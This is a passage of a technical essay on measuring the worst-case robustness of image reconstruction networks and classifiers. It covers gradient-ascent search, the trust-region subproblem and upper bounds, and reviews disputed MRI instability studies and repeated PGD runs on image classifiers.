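Power iteration is slow when the two largest singular values are nearly equal, because the two components then grow at nearly the same rate. De Sa, He and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Stochastic Power Iteration*, studied a version with momentum,

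w_{t+1} = Mw_t − βw_{t−1},

where M is a symmetric matrix and β sets the strength of the momentum. Let λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of M, the factors by which plain power iteration multiplies each component. With momentum, a component whose eigenvalue λ is above 2√β grows by (λ + √(λ² − 4β))/2 per step. A component below that threshold oscillates and grows only by √β.

The best choice, β = λ₂²/4, sets the threshold to the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂. The square root rises steeply just above the threshold, so an eigenvalue λ₁ only slightly larger than λ₂ has a much higher growth rate. If λ₁ is at most 1 and Δ = λ₁ − λ₂, the number of steps grows like 1/√Δ instead of 1/Δ.

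If B has singular values 10 and 9.9, then M = BᵀB/100 has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9801. When the two components start equal, plain power iteration needs 230 steps to make the second a hundred times smaller than the first. With the best β, 27 steps are enough.

PGA with momentum gets less than this. Without projection, its update is

δ_{t+1} = [(1 + μ)I + 2ηBᵀB]δ_t − μδ_{t−1},

which has the same form, with β = μ. But 1 + μ is never less than 2√μ, so no component falls below the threshold. A more general theorem in the appendix of De Sa and colleagues covers this case, and the growth rates in it imply that the number of steps still scales like 1/Δ. Momentum improves only the constant. When the top singular values are close, the improvement works out to a factor of

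(1 + h)/√((1 + μ + h)² − 4μ), where h = 2ησ₁².

For μ = 0.9, this is nearly 10 when the steps are tiny and 4.6 at h = 0.01. At h = 1, the setting in the table above, it is 0.9, so momentum would slow the search slightly. In this linear problem, momentum mostly makes up for a step size that is too small, and taking longer steps works better. Longer steps are a limited remedy with a real network because the gradient changes along them.

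The proof by De Sa and colleagues also doesn't cover the steps where δ leaves the ball and is projected back, because the usual projection shrinks δ but not the velocity. They rescale both stored vectors by the same number, which preserves the recurrence. When u = 0, an implementation can match this by shrinking the velocity by the same factor as δ.

A robustness metric depends only on the size of the error, so slow convergence to the right direction of δ matters only if it changes that size. Convergence is slowest when the singular values are close, but then the direction has little effect on the metric. With singular values of 10 and 9.9, every perturbation on the boundary gives at least 98% of the worst-case error. A moderate gap is more of a problem, because with values of 10 and 9, a search that has not yet left the wrong direction gives 81% of the maximum.

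### A residual gives the error two peaks

When u is not zero, the rim of the bowl is higher on one side. The smallest example has one measurement, with B = 1, u = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The error is (0.1 + δ)² for δ between −0.5 and 0.5. It has a global maximum of 0.36 at δ = 0.5 and a local maximum of 0.16 at δ = −0.5. The bottom of the bowl is at δ = −0.1.

A search that starts to the left of −0.1 climbs to the lower maximum. That stretch is 0.4 of the interval, so a uniformly random start ends there with probability 0.4. Changing the step size or adding momentum doesn't prevent this, because every gradient on that stretch points left. With one random-start search on each of many samples like this one, the average error found would be 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28, which is 22% below the true maximum of 0.36.

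Starting at zero always finds the higher maximum here, because the slope at zero points towards the side where the perturbation adds to the existing error. In the ReLU example at the beginning, starting at zero always failed and starting at a random point sometimes succeeded, so neither start is safer in general.

For a linear model with a single output, the worst case can be computed without a search. If f(y) = wᵀy, the perturbation can shift the output by any amount between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses this to solve the inner maximisation exactly at every training step of a linear model. A convex loss reaches its maximum at one end of the range, so it is enough to compare the loss at the two ends.

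### What two starts guarantee

With many outputs, maximising ‖Bδ + u‖² over a ball is a case of the trust region subproblem, the problem of minimising any quadratic function over an ℓ2 ball. The quadratic may curve up in some directions and down in others. Carmon and Duchi (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization*, note that when the eigenvalues are distinct, there is at most one local optimum that is not global, in any number of dimensions. There can still be many saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction leads to improvement.

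A search that starts at zero avoids the false peak because the parts of δ along the singular directions of B never take the wrong sign. If δᵢ is the part of δ along the i-th direction and uᵢ is the matching part of the residual, the error is a sum of terms (σᵢδᵢ + uᵢ)², plus a constant. From zero, each δᵢ moves towards the sign of uᵢ, and neither a gradient step nor the projection ever flips it. The signs also agree at the true maximum, since flipping one that disagreed would raise the error without lengthening δ. The false peak has the wrong sign in the top direction, so a search from zero never reaches it.

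The argument needs u to have some component in the top direction. Beck and Vaisbourd (2018), in *Globally Solving the Trust Region Subproblem Using Simple First-Order Methods*, use the literature's names for the two situations:

- In the "easy case", u has such a component, and a zero start converges to the global optimum.
- In the "hard case", it has none, and a random start converges to a global optimum with probability 1. Their theorem requires Bᵀu ≠ 0, and when Bᵀu = 0 the standard result on power iteration takes over.

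Since one rarely knows which case holds, they recommend running both starts and keeping the better result, which is optimal with probability 1. They don't claim that either start is enough alone. In the easy one-measurement example, a random start fails 40% of the time.

In the hard case, a search that starts at zero can end far below the true maximum. Let B = diag(1, 10), ε = 0.1 and u = (0.3, 0). The gradient's second component is zero at the start and stays zero, so the search moves along the first axis to (0.1, 0) and returns 0.16, while the true maximum is 1.09.

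An exact zero is unlikely with real data, but a value close to zero can still make a short run misleading. If u is (0.3, 0.000001), the easy case holds, so a zero start must succeed eventually. With η = 0.005, the found error rises only from 0.09 to 0.12 over the first 15 steps. The second component keeps doubling during those steps but is too small to affect the error noticeably. By step 22, the found error is 1.07. Someone who stopped at step 15 would have seen a smooth, nearly flat curve and reported about a ninth of the true worst-case error.

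These theorems describe the limit of an endless run, not how many steps it takes to get close. Beck and Vaisbourd tested 30 random easy-case problems with 1,000 variables, starting from zero. With a fixed step size, PGD took 135 steps on average to get within 10⁻⁶ of the optimum and 726 to get within 10⁻¹⁴. Choosing the step size adaptively cut these to 63 and 247. They don't prove a rate of convergence, but *Hölderian error bounds and Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality for the trust region subproblem* (2019) proves that, close to its limit, the search reduces the remaining error by a constant factor per step, except in one ill-conditioned case, where the error falls like 1/k² after k steps.

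*On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (2022) avoids the need for a second start by rewriting the problem so that projected gradient steps from one random start reach a global optimum with probability 1.

The two-start theorem doesn't cover the metric of Raj and colleagues, because that metric uses momentum. Beck and Vaisbourd require each new point to be a combination of the current point and the current gradient, and the objective must never get worse. Momentum brings in old gradients and can overshoot. Momentum probably does no harm on most linear problems, but that is a guess the theorem doesn't support.

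### An upper bound with one variable

For a linear reconstruction, the worst-case error also has an upper bound that takes very little computation. If the error found by the search equals this bound, the search has provably found the worst case. Krainovic and colleagues prove the bound as a lemma, and the derivation is short.

Take any number λ larger than σ₁². Inside the ball ε² − ‖δ‖² is never negative, so

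‖Bδ + u‖² ≤ ‖Bδ + u‖² + λ(ε² − ‖δ‖²).

Because λ exceeds σ₁², the right-hand side curves downwards in every direction. It has a single peak, and one can drop the ball and find that peak by setting the gradient to zero. In the i-th singular direction the peak is at δᵢ = σᵢuᵢ/(λ − σᵢ²), where (σᵢδᵢ + uᵢ)² − λδᵢ² equals uᵢ²/(1 − σᵢ²/λ). Adding up the directions gives

worst-case error ≤ λε² + uᵀ(I − BBᵀ/λ)⁻¹u.

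Every allowed λ gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case error, though a poor choice makes the bound loose. By the lemma, the smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case error exactly. This is unusual for a problem that isn't concave, and it holds because both the error and the constraint are quadratic.

In the one-measurement example, the bound is 0.25λ + 0.01/(1 − 1/λ). It is 0.52 at λ = 2, 0.405 at λ = 1.5, and 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 at λ = 1.2. The zero-start search also found 0.36, so its optimisation error is zero. If a random start had returned 0.16, its gap from the 0.36 bound would have been a reason to search again.

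The value 1.2 can be found without trial and error. When all the singular values equal σ, the best choice is λ = σ² + σ‖u‖/ε, and the bound becomes (εσ + ‖u‖)². When they differ, the best λ for each sample minimises a convex function of one variable, and a computer can find it almost instantly once it has the singular values of B. In the hard-case example above, the bound at λ = 100 is 1 + 0.09/0.99 = 1.09, so the 0.16 reached from the zero start is immediately suspect.

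With the exact value, one can also check a robust reconstruction derived from theory. Raj and colleagues derive the best linear B for a simplified version of their training, in which all images share one perturbation. This B is the ordinary inverse of A with its largest gains capped. For the two-pixel device with r = ε = 0.1 and equal weight on clean and perturbed errors, the cap lowers the second gain from 10 to 6.67.

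If the second pixel of the image is 0, capping the gain lowers the worst-case error from 1 to 0.44. If that pixel is 1, the capped reconstruction has a clean residual of 0.33, so its worst-case error is (0.67 + 0.33)² = 1, the same as without the cap. The worst-case error averages about 0.91 when pixel values follow a standard normal distribution. Capping the gain helps, but much less than the reduced sensitivity alone would, because the metric also includes the clean error.

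The matrix B for a full-size scanner may be too large to store or factorise. The Lanczos method needs only products of BᵀB with vectors, which take about as much computation as gradients. After t products, it returns the best perturbation in a t-dimensional space that also contains the t-th point of a plain gradient search from zero, so it can never do worse than that search. Carmon and Duchi prove that it needs only roughly the square root of the number of steps the gradient search needs. It also has trouble in the hard case, but adding a little randomness fixes this.

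### Theory and search in the work of Krainovic and colleagues

Krainovic and colleagues used these results to work out what the most robust linear denoiser looks like. In their model, the clean images lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of all images, and the measurements are the image plus Gaussian noise. The best denoiser projects the measurements onto the subspace and then multiplies by a factor α below 1. If the average image has squared length 1 and the noise inside the subspace has squared length 0.16, the robust risk for large d is

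(αε + √((1 − α)² + 0.16α²))².

The first term is the perturbation after shrinking, and the square root is the typical length of the clean residual. Without perturbations, the best α is 0.86. At ε² = 0.3, the best α is 0.66. Using 0.66 instead of 0.86 at this ε² lowers the robust risk from 0.71 to 0.63 but raises the clean error from 0.14 to 0.19.

They tested the theory by training linear maps, as one-layer networks, on perturbations found by PGA with the zero start and 2.5ε step rule described earlier. These maps' robust risks agreed with the theory. So did the robust risks of maps trained with added Gaussian noise (jittering) when they set the noise level using the theory's formula.

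The agreement is good evidence for the theory but little evidence of how well the search works, because the search can hardly fail on this problem. The ideal denoiser multiplies every direction in the subspace by the same α, so the gradient at zero points along the residual u, which is the worst direction. The search then moves in a straight line to the exact answer.

Krainovic and colleagues also ran a harder test, with unequal singular values. They used 50-dimensional signals in a 100-dimensional space and two devices, one with singular values that fell off linearly and the other geometrically. The robust risks after adversarial training again matched the predicted optimum almost exactly. The prediction is a conjecture, since their proof covers only denoising. Two errors could also in principle offset each other, because imperfect training raises the true risk while an imperfect search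 lowers the measured one. The close match for both devices and over a range of ε makes such an offset unlikely.

Still, the step rule can fail on a linear problem in a way that is hard to notice. Let B = diag(9, 10), u = (0.01, 0.001) and ε = 0.1, for which the one-variable bound gives a worst-case error of 1.00. A search that starts at zero first moves mostly along the first axis. The rule fixes the total path length at 2.5ε, which is too short for the search to turn towards the second axis. The search finds an error of about 0.84 with 100 steps and only about 0.85 with 10,000, because the rule shortens each step as the number of steps grows. Doubling the number of steps would therefore wrongly suggest that the search had converged. This check works only if the step length η stays fixed, in which case the search reaches 1.00.

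Krainovic and colleagues ran their main experiments on U-nets. The squared length of the perturbations was at most 30% of the measurements' squared length for photographs and 3% for MRI. The normally trained networks were fairly robust at denoising, more sensitive at deblurring, and most sensitive at MRI. For denoising, jittering and adversarial training gave similar robustness, but jittering took 3.0 hours of computation and adversarial training took 9.7. The jittering noise levels that worked best for denoising were close to those the linear theory predicts.

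None of these U-net figures can be checked against an exact value. The lemma doesn't apply because a U-net has no fixed B: its response to a perturbation changes with the perturbation. Proven bounds for nonlinear networks are much harder to obtain. One could compute the exact maximum for the network's linear approximation at the unperturbed input, but this would only estimate the network's own maximum, with no guarantee of being an upper or a lower bound.

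The one exception is at very large ε. The theory predicts that once ε² exceeds the average squared length of the image, the most robust denoiser outputs zero for every input, and the adversarially trained U-nets did the same. A network whose output is constant has the same error everywhere in the ball, so any search finds the maximum.

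## Are MRI reconstruction networks unstable? Three studies that disagree

Nobody can compute the exact worst case for a full-size U-net, so studies of such networks rely on gradient search alone. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups ran such searches on networks that reconstruct MRI scans. One concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods. Another found networks about as robust as a classical method. The third found every method sensitive and warned against ranking them.

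Comparing a network with classical methods helps show how much of the damage comes from the network. Classical methods use no training data and pick the simplest of the many images that fit an undersampled scan. Total-variation minimisation, for example, picks the image with the smallest sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. For images that are simple in this sense, and under suitable assumptions about the device, the error is provably at most a constant times the size of the noise. If a classical method still produces a good image under a perturbation that ruins a network's output, the measurements contained enough information to reconstruct the image well.

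### Gradient ascent with a penalty

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, by Vegard Antun and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020. Their search, as described earlier, perturbs the image and has a penalty in place of a ball. For a perturbation r, the quantity to maximise is

Q(r) = ½‖f(y + Ar) − p‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²,

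where p is either the network's clean output f(y) or the true image. It starts from a small random r and repeats

v ← γv + η∇Q(r), then r ← r + v,

with the momentum γ at 0.9 in every experiment they list.

The penalty gives poor control over the size of r. Suppose the network is linear, p is its clean output, and the network doubles r along its most sensitive direction. Along that direction, Q equals ½(4 − λ)‖r‖². With λ = 3.9 the search increases r forever, and with λ = 4.1 it shrinks r to zero. No λ gives a small but nonzero perturbation. A real network is not linear, so the growth may stop at some point. But in two of their experiments, Antun and colleagues set the size by stopping the search early. For the Deep MRI network, they stopped after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps to get three perturbations of increasing size. For the AUTOMAP network, they stopped after 12 to 24 steps with one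 choice of p and after 160 to 183 with the other, and the two choices produced visibly different artefacts.

They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT:

| Network | Scan | Share of data or number of views | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain MRI | 60% | severe distortion |
| Deep MRI | heart MRI | 33% | severe distortion |
| MRI-VN | knee MRI, 15 coils | 15% | severe artefacts |
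| DAGAN | brain MRI | 20% | none shown |
| Med 50 | CT | 50 views | moderate instability |
| Ell 50 | CT, trained on ellipses | 50 views | none shown |

The smallest perturbation of Deep MRI was invisible, but it caused artefacts in the reconstruction that a clinician could mistake for anatomy. The largest perturbation made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable. Antun and colleagues point out that a clinician would reject that image, so the largest perturbation was probably less dangerous than the smallest, even though it caused the largest error.

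They also ran two tests that need no gradient. In one, they added playing-card symbols and letters to the image and checked whether these details survived reconstruction. Ell 50 lost all of them, whereas Deep MRI kept them, despite its sensitivity to tiny perturbations. In the other, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, and the images from Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN got worse.

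Their main conclusion is that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods". They add that six networks are too few to show whether every architecture is affected, and that harmful perturbations may be rare in practice.

Classical sparsity-based methods reconstructed the same perturbed data well, so the perturbation had not destroyed the information in the measurements. This does not show that the classical methods are stable, because the search for the perturbation followed only the network's gradient. A perturbation designed for one method should do less damage to another.

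### The same attack on a classical method

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, ran the missing half of the comparison. At a fixed noise level, they searched an ℓ2 ball for the perturbation of the measurements that put the reconstruction furthest from the true image. They used projected gradient ascent with Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients, as momentum does, and also rescales each component by its recent size. They ran the search from several random starts and kept the worst perturbation.

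The number of starts depended on how much computation a problem took. There were 200 for one-dimensional signals, 100 for handwritten digits, and fewer than ten for full-size images. The paper reports only the worst of the runs. The spread between them would have shown how much error a single run misses on a reconstruction network.

Attacking total-variation minimisation is harder because its output is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula to differentiate. Genzel and colleagues treated the solver's iterations as the layers of a network and backpropagated through them. Thousands of iterations would have taken too much memory, so they computed the gradient using fewer iterations, starting close to the solution.

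The search was therefore probably weaker against the classical method. For the one-dimensional signals, it also took only 30 steps per run, compared with 300 against each network. This imbalance would make total variation look more robust than it is. Because that bias goes against Genzel and colleagues' conclusion, it makes their conclusion more credible.

They trained more than 25 networks, most of them on measurements with added noise. The table gives results for total variation, for a U-net that cleans up a rough first image, and for ItNet, which alternates a U-net with steps that make the image fit the measurements better. Each cell lists the error without noise, with random Gaussian noise and with the worst perturbation found. Errors are percentages of the image's length, and noise levels are percentages of the measurements' length.

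| Problem and noise level | Total variation | U-net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional signals, 6% | 0.0 / 9.7 / 17.2 | 2.5 / 7.7 / 18.3 | 0.5 / 5.3 / 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 10% | 15.3 / 34.2 / 50.9 | 9.8 / 12.4 / 25.1 | 2.5 / 7.3 / 18.1 |
| Simulated MRI of ellipses, 8% | 0.4 / 5.5 / 20.7 | 2.9 / 3.7 / 20.4 | 1.5 / 2.5 / 19.0 |
| Knee MRI, 2.5% | 8.4 / 8.7 / 13.0 | 8.2 / 8.3 / 9.8 | 7.1 / 7.2 / 9.2 |

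In every problem, at least one network did as well as total variation under the worst perturbation found. Both networks did clearly better on the digits and knees. The methods were close on the one-dimensional signals and the ellipses, which suit total variation because they are piecewise constant or nearly so.

Training without noise explains at most part of the instability found in the earlier study. Genzel and colleagues suggest it was the cause. In their own experiments, an ItNet trained on noiseless digits failed suddenly at a noise level of about 15%, while the version trained with noise did not. But Antun and colleagues write that AUTOMAP's training data did contain white noise, and their search still found perturbations that destroyed its images.

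Genzel and colleagues concede that they have no proof that their search found the largest possible error, but they offer two pieces of evidence that it worked well. First, the gap between random and worst-case error looked consistent across problems, so the search did not seem to fail on one problem in particular. This is weak evidence, because a search that fell short by a similar amount everywhere would produce the same pattern. Second, the search detected the sudden failure of the ItNet trained without noise. That is better evidence, though this network had an unusually large error to find.

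### The gap between worst-case and random noise

Comparing random noise with worst-case noise of the same length shows how much a perturbation's direction matters. For a linear reconstruction B with no error on clean measurements, random noise of length ε gives an average squared error of ε² times the mean of the squared singular values, counting zeros for directions that B ignores. The worst-case squared error, as before, is ε²σ₁². The worst case is much larger than the average when B amplifies a few directions much more than the rest.

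On the ellipses, the worst perturbation found for ItNet gave 7.6 times the error of random noise, compared with 3.8 times for total variation. Genzel and colleagues call the gaps comparable. The differences in error are similar (16.5 and 15.2 percentage points), but the ratios are not. Training gave ItNet a large advantage over total variation under random noise, with less than half the error, but only a small one under the worst perturbation found.

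On the knee scans, part of the gap between random noise and the perturbations found by the search comes from how errors add, rather than from sensitive directions. The error caused by random noise is usually roughly perpendicular to the error already in the image, so their squares add. The U-net's error rose from 8.18% to 8.27%, so the noise contributed about 1.22%, since √(8.18² + 1.22²) = 8.27. If a perturbation could add the same 1.22% in the same direction as the existing error, the total would be 9.40%, compared with the 9.84% that the search found. This rough calculation treats the network as linear and the average over images as a single image, but it suggests that most of the U-net's increase could come from alignment with its clean error. The same calculation for total variation gives 10.5%, well short of the 13.0% that the search found.

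The sampling pattern also affects stability. When Genzel and colleagues sampled k-space along parallel lines instead of lines through the centre, both total variation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the scan contained more data. Parallel lines record little about certain vertical features, so a small change in the measurements can add or remove these features in the reconstruction.

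### Four methods without a ranking

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, used a more realistic scanner model with 15 receiver coils and a quarter of the usual data. They compared four methods on ten knee images:

- a U-net;
- VarNet, a larger trained network that repeatedly checks its image against the measurements;
- ConvDecoder, an untrained network that they fit to each scan separately;
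- ℓ1 minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image with few large wavelet coefficients.

For the U-net and VarNet, they used projected gradient steps to move the output as far as possible from the clean output. They had first considered Antun and colleagues' penalised objective but found it hard to tune λ to reach a chosen perturbation size.

The other two methods solve an optimisation problem for each scan, so Darestani and colleagues merged that problem with the attack. For ℓ1 minimisation they looked for a trial image z and a perturbation δ that together minimise

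½‖Az − (Ax + δ)‖² + λ‖Hz‖₁ − β‖z − x‖²,

with δ in the ball. Here H is the wavelet transform. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction problem, and the last one pushes z away from the true image x. After a few steps they discarded z, kept δ, and ran the normal reconstruction on the perturbed measurements.

They then tested all four methods on every perturbation. Each method lost quality under the perturbation designed for it, at sizes of up to 8% of the measurements' length. Perturbations designed for the U-net had a fairly mild effect on ℓ1 minimisation, and vice versa. This explains how Antun and colleagues could see classical methods survive, since they had tested those methods only on perturbations designed for networks.

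Genzel and colleagues had found a different pattern on the ellipses at 8% noise. The perturbation designed for ItNet produced the same ellipse-shaped artefacts in total variation, but perturbations designed for total variation did not transfer to networks. They infer that the attack on ItNet added real ellipse-like features to the measurements, which any accurate method would reconstruct. Whether a perturbation transfers evidently depends on the images, the device and the pair of methods, so a transfer test is a poor substitute for attacking each method directly.

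Darestani and colleagues tell readers not to rank the methods by their curves, in which ConvDecoder looks slightly more robust than the U-net and ℓ1 minimisation, and VarNet looks slightly less robust. The search may have found the worst case for ℓ1 minimisation but missed it for the U-net, and the results would not show this. They note that both earlier studies have the same problem.

The warning applies especially to their own experiment because they used different searches for different methods. The merged search follows the gradient of a substitute objective, and there is no reason to expect it to underestimate the worst-case error by the same amount as PGD does on a U-net.

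The errors found are lower bounds on the worst-case error, so they do establish that all four methods are sensitive. The abstract also claims that deep networks improve performance "without compromising robustness", which the experiment can't support for worst-case perturbations. The paper's closing sentence says more carefully that the group could not find the best networks to be more sensitive than classical methods.

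### What theory adds

Gottschling, Antun, Adcock and Hansen, in *The troublesome kernel* (2020), traced the instability to the kernel of A, the set of image changes that the device cannot detect. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the measurements of two images x and x′ differ by at most ε, and a method reconstructs both images to within an error e. The perturbation δ = Ax′ − Ax is then in the ball. Adding it to the measurements of x gives those of x′, so the method returns an image within e of x′, and therefore at least ‖x′ − x‖ − e away from x.

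Suppose that images of a knee with and without a small tear differ by 5, but their measurements differ by only 0.1. A method that reconstructs both images to within 0.5 must then have a worst-case error of at least 4.5 at ε = 0.1. This lower bound requires no gradient or search, and it holds for any method, classical or learned, that is accurate on both images. A classical method can avoid it only by reconstructing at least one of the images inaccurately, for instance by smoothing the tear away. For a network that has learned to recover finer detail, the bound applies to more such pairs.

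Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists but no training algorithm can compute it to the desired accuracy. They also built networks from the steps of a classical solver and proved them stable and accurate under certain conditions, so neural networks are not inherently unstable. The theorem doesn't establish how stable a particular trained U-net is.

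Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, object to the claim that classical methods are just as vulnerable. Many of these methods minimise ½‖Au − y‖² + R(u), where the convex function R measures how complicated the image u is. Let u₁ and u₂ be the reconstructions from measurements y₁ and y₂, and let p₁ and p₂ be the slopes of R there. At a minimum the slopes balance, so Aᵀ(Au − y) + p = 0 for each reconstruction. Subtracting one equation from the other and taking the inner product with u₁ − u₂ gives

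‖Au₁ − Au₂‖² + ⟨p₁ − p₂, u₁ − u₂⟩ = ⟨y₁ − y₂, Au₁ − Au₂⟩.

The right-hand side is at most ½‖y₁ − y₂‖² + ½‖Au₁ − Au₂‖², and therefore

½‖Au₁ − Au₂‖² + ⟨p₁ − p₂, u₁ − u₂⟩ ≤ ½‖y₁ − y₂‖².

Convexity makes the second term on the left nonnegative, so if the measurements are perturbed, those computed from the reconstructed image change by no more than the size of the perturbation. This upper bound is proved for every perturbation, and ordinary networks have no comparable bound.

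But the reconstruction can change a lot in ℓ2 distance, the quantity in dispute, without violating this bound. The first term is unaffected by any change in the kernel of A, and the second can be small for two images that look quite different. Classical methods are provably stable by the bound's measure, but the attacks by Genzel, Darestani and their colleagues still damage them as measured by ℓ2 distance.

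Auras and colleagues illustrate the difference on one-dimensional signals, with a perturbation of squared length 20.48. The squared change in Au was within the limit for total variation, at 10.34, but above it for a U-net, at 21.43, and for the Tiramisu network, at 28.45. Total variation also had a smaller final squared error than the U-net, 11.54 against 25.51, which is the opposite of what Genzel and colleagues usually found. This reversal deserves little weight because the reported attack was a single gradient step and the perturbation was more than five times as long as the noise used in training.

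### Does the worst case matter without an adversary?

An MRI scanner is a closed system, and nobody normally tampers with its measurements. Genzel and colleagues consider random noise a more realistic test than the worst case, which they see mainly as a reassuring limit on what could go wrong.

Geometry supports them on random noise. Their knee scans had 17,178 measurements, and in that many dimensions a random perturbation typically has less than 1% of its length along any direction chosen in advance. The chance that it has even 5% is below one in a billion. If the damage came from a single direction, thermal noise would practically never cause it.

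However, the damage could come from a wide range of directions, and the random-noise experiments test this only coarsely. Genzel and colleagues drew 50 noise samples for one knee image and got nearly identical errors, but 50 draws without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. For this reason, Antun and colleagues had called for large statistical tests, run separately for each network and sampling pattern.

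Real scanner faults also differ from Gaussian noise. Darestani and colleagues list coil failure, magnet drift and patient movement. Each produces a structured error that could lie much closer to a damaging direction than thermal noise does, as Saberi and colleagues showed with k-space spikes. A sensible test would search for the worst case within such a family of faults. The full ℓ2 ball contains mostly perturbations that no scanner would produce, so its worst case gives a cautious limit on the error in practice but doesn't predict it.

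A small reconstruction error may matter more when software, rather than a person, reads the scan. Genzel and colleagues attached a digit classifier to several reconstruction methods and attacked the combined system. The reconstructed digit in their example stayed recognisable to a person, but the classifier's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to zero as the noise level rose. The same happened with total variation, so using a provably robust reconstruction method did not protect the classifier.

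Robustness in the ℓ2 ball may also be a poor guide to which method to use. Darestani and colleagues measured how well the four methods reconstructed real abnormalities in 22 annotated knee images. VarNet did best, though it had looked slightly more vulnerable to perturbations than the others, and ℓ1 minimisation did worst. All four methods lost a similar amount of quality on scans from another source or another part of the body. For a hospital choosing between these methods, I think such tests would be more informative than comparing estimates of worst-case error whose accuracy is unknown.

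### Results from 2025 and 2026

*On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) extends the worst case to another part of the scan by perturbing the positions in k-space where the scanner takes its samples. For sampling along radial lines, a single gradient step shifts the positions within an ℓ∞ ball. For sampling on a grid, the method uses the size of the gradient to choose eight entries of the sampling pattern, then switches them on or off. The perturbations are used in training, in the hope that a network that copes with them will also cope with milder errors, such as small timing delays. According to the paper, they do not imitate a specific scanner fault.

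The dispute remains open. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, from February 2026, reports that its attack on a U-net and a VarNet contradicts an earlier finding that networks are resilient. It describes the literature as leaning towards the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but without a consensus yet. The contradiction partly depends on how stability is defined, because a network can match total variation in total squared error and still produce a small false detail. Comparing networks with classical methods on false details would require running the same targeted search against both.

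None of the three studies attacked a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps, and when it reconstructs a scan, each step also pulls the image towards the measurements (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*). Genzel and colleagues expected generative methods to be about as robust as their own networks, because those methods usually make more use of the known physics, but they did not test this.

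PGA is awkward to apply to diffusion models. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and the same measurements give a different image on each run, so the experimenter must fix the random numbers or average over them. That choice affects what the resulting error means. Suppose a scan is consistent with two quite different images, with probabilities of 51% and 49%, and a tiny perturbation swaps those probabilities. A method that returns the most probable image would switch from one to the other, while a diffusion model that samples correctly would still return each about half the time. But if the experimenter fixes the random numbers, a search could find a perturbation that flips one particular sample, and the measured error would be large even though the distribution of images had hardly changed.

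## Repeated runs on image classifiers: what a single run misses

For image classifiers, unlike the MRI networks, researchers have often published results for both a single run and many runs. The extra runs sometimes make no difference, but in the most extreme case they lower accuracy from 39% to 5%.

### A hundred thousand runs per image

Mądry and colleagues provide the best evidence for relying on one run. They took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 and drew 100,000 uniformly random starting points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image. From every point they ran PGD until the loss stopped rising, on both normally and adversarially trained networks.

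On each image, the final losses formed a tight cluster without outliers. The size of these losses depended heavily on how the network was trained. In plots of 20 runs on one image, the loss axis goes up to about 150 for the normally trained digit network and 5 for the adversarially trained one. For the CIFAR-10 networks, it goes up to about 80 and 0.3, respectively.

The runs' end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them. The ball therefore contains many separate local maxima with nearly equal loss, so the estimate hardly depends on which one a run reaches.

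From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no search using only the gradient of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every such search. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with limited computing power.

They also say that the experiment doesn't rule out isolated peaks that are much higher. For the images they tested, if 100,000 random starts all miss a peak, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 starts in 100,000 lead to it. Random starts therefore rarely reach such a peak, but this is only weak evidence that the ball contains none. A digit has 784 pixels, so a box half as wide as the ball in every pixel fills only 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Random starts will almost certainly never land in such a box, and a run reaches a peak inside it only if the slopes outside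 lead there.

Ten images are also a small sample, and the accuracy figures in the same paper suggest that other digits behave differently. With 40 steps per run, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.2% on their adversarially trained digit network after one run and 90.4% after 20. The extra runs therefore caused errors on another 2.8% of the test images. If 2.8% of digits are misclassified only after extra runs, a random sample of five digits has an 87% chance of including none of them.

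Runs that end with similar losses can still produce different labels. With ten labels, a loss above −ln(0.1) = 2.30 guarantees a mistake, because the right label then has a probability below 0.1 and some other label must have more. A loss below −ln(0.5) = 0.69 guarantees the right label, since its probability is then above 0.5. On a normally trained network, the runs end so far above 2.30 that any one of them finds a mistake. On an adversarially trained network, the losses can fall between the two limits, where a slightly higher loss may be enough to change the label.

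Runs beyond the first few dozen found little more on a similar digit network, which Mądry's group had released as a public challenge. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) measured 89.0% accuracy under attack with 50 runs of 100 steps and 88.2% with 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps, which required 360 times as many gradients.

### Logit pairing

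The clearest case against a single run concerns three defences from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logits are the scores a classifier computes for the labels before converting them to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty during training when an image and its perturbed version get different logits. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of unperturbed images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The last two are attractive because they need no search during training.

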